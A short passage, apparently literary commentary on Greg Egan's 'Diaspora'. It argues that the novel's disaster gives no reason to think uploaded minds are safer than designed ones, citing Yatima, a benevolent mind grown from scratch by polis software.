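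The disaster gives good reason to think that software survives exploding stars better than flesh does, but no reason to think that uploads are less dangerous than designed minds. Yatima, who risks a good deal to save the biological people, was not uploaded from a human. The polis's software grew Yatima from scratch, checked for abnormalities during the process and granted citizenship as soon as the new mind became self-aware.
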